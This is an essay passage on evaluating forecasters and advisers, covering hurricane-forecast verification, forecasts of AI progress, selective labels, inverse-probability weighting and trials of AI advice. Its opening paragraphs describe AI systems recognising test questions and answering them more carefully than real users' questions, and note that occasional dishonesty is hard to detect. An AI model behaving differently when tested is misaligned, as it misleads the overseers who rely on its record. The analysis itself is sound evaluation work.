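A record shows how a forecaster behaved under the conditions in which it was earned. The basketball contestant designed his entry to win a prize, and he might have given different probabilities to a friend who asked which team was likely to win. Conversely, a consultant may forecast honestly in public tournaments, where there is nothing to gain from misleading anyone, but exaggerate a merger's chances of success to a client who will pay for more work if it goes ahead.

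AI systems may also recognise when someone is testing them, because benchmark questions often follow familiar templates. A system that knows it is in a backtest can sometimes work out the answer from that fact alone, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth. Paleka and colleagues note that this exploitation need not be deliberate, since it can result from ordinary efforts to raise a score. A live test removes the clues from hindsight, but a system could still recognise the type of question and answer it more carefully than it would a customer's question.

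One precaution is to score a random sample of the forecasts that a system makes in ordinary use, without any sign of which ones will be scored. This makes the record representative, but it may not expose occasional dishonesty. Suppose a system shifts its forecast by 20 percentage points on one question in fifty, where the true probability is 50%. Its average Brier score worsens by only 0.0008. Detecting that difference would take about 10,000 questions, even with a complete set of honest forecasts for comparison. An investigator who already suspected which subject the system was misleading people about would need only about 200 questions on that subject.

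## Whether a record carries over to other subjects, longer horizons and rarer events

Even a long and honest record helps with a new question only if that question resembles the ones already scored. An average can hide how much depends on this. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions about the next three months and 0.25 on questions about the next ten years, which is no better than saying 50% every time. If 90% of the questions in her record are short-range, her average is

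0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.115.

A client who asks her only about the next decade should expect 0.25. If her record contained only short-range questions, nobody would know about the 0.25.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is a favourable case, because next month's questions are much like last month's. Every six hours while a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of its centre and the strength of its winds at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. NHC's *Forecast Verification* explains the scoring. After each season, analysts use all the available data to reconstruct each storm's path, called the best track. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best track, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed. NHC averages the errors separately for each lead time. A forecast counts only if the storm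 was still a tropical cyclone at the time being forecast, so the record excludes forecasts for times after a storm had died out.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) accounts for some storms being harder to forecast than others by comparing the errors of the National Hurricane Center (NHC) with those of CLIPER5, a simple model based on how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving. In 2025, NHC's three-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions were off by an average of 85 nautical miles and CLIPER5's by 294, which gives NHC a skill of 1 − 85/294 = 71%.

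In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on an AI model that forecasts tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance that would normally take about a decade. That comparison was a backtest on storms from 2023 and 2024, but the model has also made live forecasts since 2025. The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles, counting only the occasions when both the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) and the model made a forecast.

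| Days ahead | Atlantic, NHC | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, NHC | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The model's five-day forecasts for the Atlantic were slightly less accurate than NHC's, but this is weak evidence because the comparison used only 59 forecasts from at most eleven named storms. Successive forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together. If the correlation within each storm were 0.5, the 59 would be equivalent to fewer than 20 independent forecasts. By 6 September 2026, however, the model's track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific were beating NHC's by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*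 (2026). KION reported that NHC's Wallace Hogsett and a DeepMind representative have both warned against judging a model by one storm.

This record is informative because the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues hundreds of forecasts a year, the outcomes are known within five days, and the error measures stay the same from season to season. Unlike market prices, storms also don't respond to forecasts. NHC publishes the errors of its individual forecasts back to 1970, so outsiders can check its averages. That matters because Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 comparison, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper.

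A good record on one measure may not carry over to another measure of the same storms. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) forecast storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than assuming typical behaviour. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes this to the training method and a grid too coarse to capture a storm's inner core. Yet DeepMind's model uses data at about the same resolution, roughly 28 kilometres, and forecasts intensity about as well as the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind says nobody fully understands why. Forecasters could only find out how well either model predicts intensity by scoring its intensity forecasts.

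A low average error also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are easy to act on. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its forecasts jumped around while NHC's shifted steadily east. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't reverse evacuation decisions every six hours.

### Forecasts of AI progress

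Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel in which 60 of them, along with more than 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, forecast the future of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts from this panel and elsewhere with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

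| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

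Todd's two forecasts were already higher than most of the panel's. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The superforecasters also came closest of the groups on a subject they know well, forecasting itself. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 their median forecast had AI beating their ForecastBench score by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. The Institute announced likely parity in July 2026.

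The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5%, according to Alexander. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

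The wording of a question can make a large difference to how a forecast turns out. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035. The Riemann proof may never count because a mathematician worked on it with the AI models, so this forecast could turn out better than the 5% forecast did.

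Some experts told Alexander that they saw no problem with how forecasters handle AI. One defense of the forecasters is that calibrated people should sometimes be surprised. Someone who gives 5% to each of twenty independent events should expect one of them to happen, and people will remember that one. As evidence about who forecasts better, that event favors a rival who gave it 30% by only 6 to 1.

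The surprises may also share a cause, like the fifty policies that depended on one election. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of five AI benchmarks reaching some high score. The chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000 if the results were independent, but 1 in 10 if they all depended on whether AI kept improving at its recent pace. Todd gives a similar explanation for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the two trends. When the faster one continued, those forecasts were all too low.

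This defence works better for one bad year than for several. According to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and after the first year they could have learned from their mistakes. Todd reports forecasting better after late 2025, partly after learning that a benchmark score's rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By summer 2026 everyone could see how fast AI was improving at mathematics, but the forecast was still 5%. This is a good reason to give superforecasters' general record less weight on AI questions, though it is weak evidence about their accuracy on elections.

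The most optimistic forecasters do not necessarily have the best judgment. Someone who always expects rapid progress will look good whenever progress is rapid, so 18 months of rapid progress cannot show whether company leaders would have foreseen a slowdown. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI advanced even faster than it did in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measures they could check had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

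A record of forecasting benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations put the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly could therefore still greatly overestimate how much work AI can do.

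### Longer horizons

Calibration can differ between forecast horizons only days apart, even when the forecasters and the subject stay the same. NHC also forecasts the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 721 such forecasts for the eastern Pacific in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but the seven-day ones were too low across most of the range, from 10% to 80%. The forecasters can correct this because they get hundreds of results a year, whereas someone making ten-year forecasts might wait a decade for the first result.

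Some errors are almost invisible at short range and serious at long range. Suppose Sam forecasts whether various trends will continue. Each trend has a 5% chance of breaking in any three-month period, but Sam thinks the chance is 2%. On three-month questions, Sam says 98% when the right answer is 95%. By the earlier formula, it would take about 1,700 independent questions to detect this. Over ten years, or 40 periods, the chance that a trend survives is

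0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%,

while Sam's figure is 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%. An excellent short-range record would give no warning of this.

Few long-range forecasting records exist. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose two subjects that change slowly, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. Short-range results can therefore offer some guidance about the long range, but we can't tell from these two subjects how far that holds for faster-changing ones, such as technology.

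In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple reference forecast to show how difficult the questions had been. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* mentions a 2022 review that found futurists' predictions generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. But futurists often become known for bold predictions, so their failures may not be good evidence about careful forecasters who state probabilities.

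There is hardly any live evidence of how well AI systems forecast more than a year ahead. ForecastBench's ten-year questions won't resolve for years, and in early 2026 Good Judgment noted that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range and rich in data, while those that needed more judgment were still pending. Progress on short-range questions may not carry over to longer ones, since in tests by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models did worse on some long-range forecasts of explosive growth. The accuracy of current systems on ten-year questions is unknown, and any estimate made now has to rely on a substitute for the distant outcome.

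### How long it takes to measure a rare risk

Suppose Tara puts the risk of some disaster at 1% a year and Uma puts it at 0.1%. Their disagreement matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. Each year without the disaster favours Uma, but only by

0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009 to 1.

After T such years the ratio is (0.999 / 0.99)ᵀ.

| Years without the disaster | What they favour |
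|---|---|
| 10 | Uma, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | Uma, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | Uma, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 331 | Uma, by 20 to 1 |

It therefore takes about 331 years without a disaster to favour Uma by 20 to 1. Even if she is right, there is a 28% chance of a disaster in that time. One disaster favours Tara by 10 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 254 years without one. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, and few risks would for that long.

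The difference barely affects ordinary scores. If Tara is right, Uma's expected Brier score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008 per year.

Evaluators can sometimes build up a record faster by pooling similar cases. A thousand dams provide 331 years of experience in about four months if the dams are alike and fail independently. A flood that hit fifty of them at once would weaken the evidence. Evaluators can't pool cases for a disaster that would affect the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

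Hurricane forecasters face a milder version of the problem with rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which made up an unusually high share of all forecasts, about 10%. NHC's average intensity errors from 60 hours onward were 40 to 50% above those of the previous five years. Its skill relative to a simple reference model still improved from 43% to 50% at three days, because the model's errors rose even more. But anyone relying on NHC's earlier average error would have expected much smaller errors in 2025.

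A model can at least represent rare possibilities by running many simulations. DeepMind's system made 50 predictions for each storm in 2025 and makes 1,000 in 2026. A scenario with a 1% chance has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50 independent runs, but should appear about ten times in 1,000. The larger number of runs lets the system distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% one in its forecasts. Checking whether those probabilities are right takes many storms.

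### Questions that resolve soon

Forecasts can't be scored until the questions resolve, so benchmarks tend to use questions that resolve quickly. An event with a 1% chance per year has only about a 0.2% chance of happening in any eleven weeks. Even if an eleven-week test included 100 such disasters, all independent, there would be an 81% chance that none of them would happen. A forecaster who had dismissed them all, as Quinn did, would then score slightly better than one who had not.

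Adding long-range questions to a test that covers a short period can make matters worse. Paleka and colleagues cite a dataset covering June 2023 to January 2024 that included the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Like the question about Queen Elizabeth, it could have resolved only one way by the time of the test. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 such questions about the next twelve years, and each event has a 2% chance of happening in any year. After one year, about 20 questions will have resolved, all of them "yes", though only about 22% of the events will happen within the twelve years. A test built from the resolved questions would reward forecasters for overestimating the chance of such events. Leaving out long-range questions avoids this problem, but the test then covers only short horizons.

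Writing the questions afterwards can also leave out important events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down early in 2025. Before the shutdown, a question about its third-quarter revenue would have been reasonable, and the correct answer would have been zero. But journalists write less about a company that no longer exists, so a program that generates questions from later news stories will probably never produce that one.

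A skewed set of questions can still be useful. Paleka and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a collection of pictures for training vision systems, contains a disproportionate number of dog breeds, yet what systems learned from it was still useful for other images. But they find little evidence that forecasting benchmarks generalise as well.

Averages make the imbalance harder to see because they usually give every question the same weight. Suppose one system beats another by 0.003 points on each of 990 everyday questions but does worse by 0.2 on each of ten questions about wars and financial crises. It gains 2.97 points on the everyday questions and loses 2 on the others, so it ranks higher, although most governments would be better off with the other system. Weighting questions by importance would change the ranking but would also make the result depend heavily on ten outcomes.

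Forecasts are sometimes more accurate in consequential cases. From 2021 to 2025, NHC's track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect. Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because forecasters had more data on those storms, for example from aircraft that flew into them. The difference was visible because NHC had enough of these cases to score them separately.

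## Judging advice when only the chosen action's outcome is seen

Meteorologists can score a hurricane forecast whether or not anyone acts on it, but advice to evacuate a town is harder to judge. If everyone leaves and nobody dies, the mayor never learns how many would have died if they had stayed.

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Y(a) stands for the outcome that would follow if someone took action a, with higher numbers being better. A recommendation was the better choice if

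Y(recommended) > Y(alternative),

but nobody ever sees both. Advisers can't foresee luck, so a fairer test is whether the recommended action does better on average over many similar cases.

Suppose Victor and Wendy each advise 100 patients to have an operation, and all of them do.

| Adviser | Recovered after the operation (seen) | Would have recovered without it (not seen) | Effect of the advice |
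|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | 95 | 99 | 4 fewer recoveries |
| Wendy | 40 | 10 | 30 more recoveries |

Victor has an excellent success rate because most of his patients were barely ill, even though his advice made them worse off on average. Nobody sees the third column, so a new patient who compares success rates will choose him over Wendy.

Even the full table would not show how many people Victor harmed. Five of his patients failed to recover after the operation, and one patient would have failed to recover without it. If that patient was among the five, the operation harmed four people and helped nobody; otherwise, it harmed five and helped one.

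### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

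The students rated both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

People still show outcome bias when they can see how the rejected option would have turned out. When Baron and Hershey's subjects judged monetary gambles, they rated the thinking behind a choice as better if the rejected option had turned out badly.

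Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence about a decision. If a surgeon's patient dies and nobody knows what odds the surgeon faced, the death is some reason to suspect that the odds were poor. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes can teach people about probabilities, but only over a series of similar decisions. The students couldn't justify judging by the outcome in these ways, because they already knew that the risk was 8%.

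### Why judging the reasoning is not enough

Experts can avoid outcome bias by judging the reasoning without seeing the outcomes, but their judgments can still be misleading, as a study of AI advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, shows. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read feedback from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly considered the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes without knowing which plans were revised preferred the revised ones.

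A physician at the clinic had also examined each patient. These physicians compared the two plans without knowing which was which, and saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that came back negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

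The academic reviewers could judge only what was in the notes. If a health worker missed a symptom, neither the AI nor the reviewers had that information, so a plan could be sensible given the notes and still be wrong for the patient.

The on-site physicians' opinions are not patient outcomes either. For ethical reasons, the physicians treated all the patients themselves, so nobody's health depended on the AI's advice. But they had information that was missing from the notes, and taking it into account removed most of the apparent benefit.

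### Selective labels

Sometimes past decisions reveal outcomes for only one of two possible actions. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The court finds out whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases them. A "label" is the outcome that an algorithm tries to predict, and the judges' choices select which labels exist.

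When only the chosen action's outcome is seen, an adviser who is stricter than the decision-makers is easier to evaluate than one who is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing an algorithm on a lender's old applications. If the algorithm would have refused a loan that the staff had approved, he could check whether the borrower had repaid. He had no repayment record to check when it would have approved a loan that the staff had refused.

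Suppose the algorithm would have approved 60 applicants. The staff approved 50 of them, and five of those defaulted. The staff rejected the other ten, who might all have repaid or all have defaulted. The algorithm's approvals would therefore have led to between 5 and 15 defaults, and narrowing that range requires further assumptions.

The ten might not have behaved like the 50, because the staff may have had good reasons for refusing them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that judges and borrowers probably act on private information that the records do not fully capture. Suppose the records put 200 defendants in the same risk category. A judge releases the 100 who seem reliable in court, and 10 of them fail to return. An adviser who would have released all 200 might expect 20 failures. But if 30 of the detained defendants would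 have failed to return, the total would be 40, and the court's data would be the same in both cases.

Differences between judges can recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges, so the two groups differ only by chance.

| Who decides | Released | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 72 |
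| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains 100 more | 800 | 50 |

The algorithm picks 100 of the 900 people the lenient judge released to detain instead, 40 of whom failed to return. Only 50 of the remaining 800 failed to return, so the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. No outcome is missing, because everyone the algorithm judged had been released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method "contraction" and credits it with showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

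Contraction can't show what would have happened to the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In their simulations, the algorithm releases some people whom judges had detained, so the estimates depend partly on assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

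### Scoring a new adviser on old decisions

If the earlier decision-maker chose partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice, evaluators can estimate how well a new adviser would have done, without trying out the advice. They keep the cases in which the earlier choice matched the new recommendation, and give more weight to those in which a match was unlikely.

For each case i, let a be the action taken, p the probability with which the old policy took it, y the outcome and r the new adviser's recommendation. The estimate is

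V = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = rᵢ] × yᵢ / pᵢ,

where 1[aᵢ = rᵢ] is 1 if the action matches the recommendation and 0 if it does not. To see why this works, take a case in which the old policy had probability p of choosing the recommended action. With probability p, the case contributes Y(r)/p, and otherwise it contributes 0. Its average contribution is

p × Y(r)/p + (1 − p) × 0 = Y(r),

which is the outcome the recommendation would have produced. Averaging over all the cases therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how well the adviser would have done. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

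Suppose a clinic reminds patients about appointments by phone or text. It has been phoning a random 80% of those who missed an earlier appointment and a random 50% of the rest. A new adviser recommends phoning everyone who missed an earlier appointment and texting everyone else.

| Patient | Missed one before? | Clinic's choice | Probability of that choice | Recommendation | Attended? | Contribution |
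|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Phone | 0.8 | Phone | Yes | 1.25 |
| 2 | Yes | Phone | 0.8 | Phone | No | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | Text | 0.2 | Phone | Yes | 0 (no match) |
| 4 | No | Text | 0.5 | Text | Yes | 2 |
| 5 | No | Phone | 0.5 | Text | Yes | 0 (no match) |
| 6 | No | Text | 0.5 | Text | No | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.25, so the estimated attendance rate under the new advice is 3.25 / 6, or about 54%. Patient 4 counts double because the clinic phoned about half of the patients like her, and we don't know how they would have responded to a text.

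Six decisions are far too few. If patient 6 had attended, the estimate would have been 88%. Suppose the true attendance rate under the new advice is 70%, and evaluators want a standard error of 5 percentage points. They would need 84 patients if the clinic followed the advice, 364 if the old policy matched the advice half the time, and about 28,000 if it matched 1% of the time.

The method fails completely if the old policy never took the recommended action. If the clinic had always phoned patients who missed an appointment, an adviser who recommended texting them would get a contribution of 0 from each, however well texts would have worked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is a realistic problem in courts, because some defendants may be ineligible for bail.

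Most people don't choose actions at random or record how likely they were to choose each one. Evaluators can estimate these probabilities from the records, but then they have to assume that nothing outside the records influenced both the choice and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by making an assumption of this kind and requiring that outcomes have a real chance of being observed in every type of case. When decision-makers may have used unrecorded information, it gives only a range of possible answers.

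The formula works poorly for rare and important decisions, even if somebody randomises the choice. Suppose a company's board tosses a coin between two strategies, and the one its adviser recommended would earn $50 million. If the coin picks that strategy, the formula estimates its value at $100 million, and otherwise it estimates zero. The estimates would average out correctly over a thousand such boards, but this board gets only one, which is useless to it because it is wrong by $50 million either way.

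Doubly robust estimators make better use of limited data by adding a statistical model that predicts the outcome of each action. If m(r) is the model's prediction for the recommended action, each case contributes

m(r) + 1[a = r] × (y − m(r)) / p.

Cases without a match now contribute a model's prediction instead of 0, and the matched cases correct the model's errors. These corrections cancel the model's errors on average if the probabilities are right, and they average zero if the model is right, even when the probabilities are wrong. Evaluators therefore need only one of the two to be right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

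With a model that predicts 70% attendance for every patient, the estimate for the clinic becomes 48%. If 70% is correct, evaluators would need about 170 patients instead of 364. But where the old policy never took the recommended action, there are no matches to correct the model, so the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the model's predictions.

### Randomized trials of AI advice

A randomized trial avoids the problem of private information by assigning the advice at random. Any other differences between the two groups at the start are then due to chance, so the control group's average outcome estimates how the advised group would have done without the advice.

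The classic business example tested a model now several generations old. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave half a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

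The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such experiments, explains that weaker owners tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could lower revenue or raise costs if they didn't suit the business. This explanation is less certain than the difference in results because it comes from an exploratory analysis of the chats.

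Two business studies from 2026 are more encouraging but don't test whether AI advice improves a business. *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment with 515 startups. Founders who learned how other companies organised work around AI identified 44% more uses for it. The researchers also reported differences in revenue, but the founders had received training in using AI rather than advice from it. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for a control group. That comparison included only 52 students, and a well-graded plan may still fail as a business.

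The strongest recent evidence comes from medicine. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, built an AI tool that comments on clinicians' notes as they write them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

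Expert reviewers again preferred the work done with AI, and the odds that they considered a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics (at one, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group), so Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have prevented a few failures per 1,000 patients or none, and a large benefit is unlikely. Detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

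*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) also reports disappointing results, from a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. About 60% said they had followed it even for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

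Without randomisation, AI advice can look much better than it is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small firms. Firms at least eight years old gained nothing. Younger firms may have gained from using AI, but firms that were already growing may also have been more likely to adopt it.

### What a trial establishes

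A trial of this kind measures the average benefit of giving a particular group of people access to a particular version of an adviser. The average can combine gains for some people with losses for others, as it did among the Kenyan business owners.

The result also depends on whether people follow the advice. If it has no effect on those who ignore it, then

effect of access = share who follow the advice × average effect on those who follow it.

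If following the advice raises recovery rates by 5 percentage points but only 20% of users follow it, access raises the average by only 1 point. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a 5-point one. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. The experts considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Better advice might not have helped much if clinicians had kept ignoring it. In the British trial, ignored advice is a less likely explanation because most people said they had followed it.

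The effect of access is the right measure for a manager deciding whether to give staff an AI tool, because the staff, like the people in a trial, will ignore some of the advice. It does not measure how well the AI would decide on its own. D'Amour explains that even when some labels are missing, a trial can measure the difference between people with and without AI help, but it can only give a range for the AI's performance alone.

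Human discretion can make decisions much better or much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that lenient recommendations made judges 50% more likely to choose lenient bail terms in borderline cases, perhaps because judges who had followed an algorithm would be blamed less if something went wrong. If so, advice can change decisions without giving the judge new information about the defendant.

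Finally, the result comes from a single model version. The Penda trial used GPT-4o as released in May 2025 and stopped enrolling patients that July. The results came out in June 2026, after newer models had overtaken GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues suggest treating the results as a benchmark for that time. As with forecasting records, anyone applying them to a newer model has to guess how much the change of model matters.

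### Decisions that happen only once

Many of the most important decisions have no useful logs and can't be randomised. A government deciding whether to join a military alliance has no file of a thousand similar choices with recorded probabilities, and it can't assign half the country to join and half to stay out.

Pooling an adviser's work for many clients does not help much. Suppose good strategic advice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Even if a coin flip decided whether each client followed it, an evaluator would need about 770 decisions, or 385 years at two decisions a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit with the usual statistical test. In practice, clients choose whether to follow the advice, and those who do may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

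A large decision can also affect the option that was not chosen. If the foundation from the first section funds vaccine A, researchers may leave the team working on vaccine B. Even if another donor funds B later, its progress would not show what the team could have achieved with the foundation's money at the start.

Before it chooses, the foundation can at least ask its adviser for two conditional forecasts: the chance that regulators will license vaccine A by 2030 if the foundation funds A, and the chance that they will license vaccine B by then if it funds B. It can later score the forecast for the vaccine it funds.

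## Forecasting the effects of actions that may not be taken

Suppose an adviser forecasts the results of funding each of two vaccines, and a foundation funds the one with the better forecast. It has to discard the other forecast because its condition was never met. Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions are met gives the adviser a track record, but it also lets him influence which of his forecasts count.

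### How hiding the better option can pay

Suppose the adviser, Xavier, believes that vaccine A has a 60% chance of being licensed if the foundation funds it, and that vaccine B has a 10% chance. He wants the best possible Brier score.

| Xavier's answers | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Vaccine funded | His expected Brier score | Chance of a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 10% | A | 0.24 | 60% |
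| Dishonest | 5% | 10% | B | 0.09 | 10% |

He gets a much better score by making A look hopeless, because B's failure is easier to predict. The lie would not show up in his record either, because his forecast for B was honest. If he treats many clients this way, he will look perfectly calibrated, since all his false forecasts concern options that nobody chose.

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honesty about every option the expert's single best strategy. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that experts have no incentive to be accurate about options the client will never try.

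### Giving every option some chance

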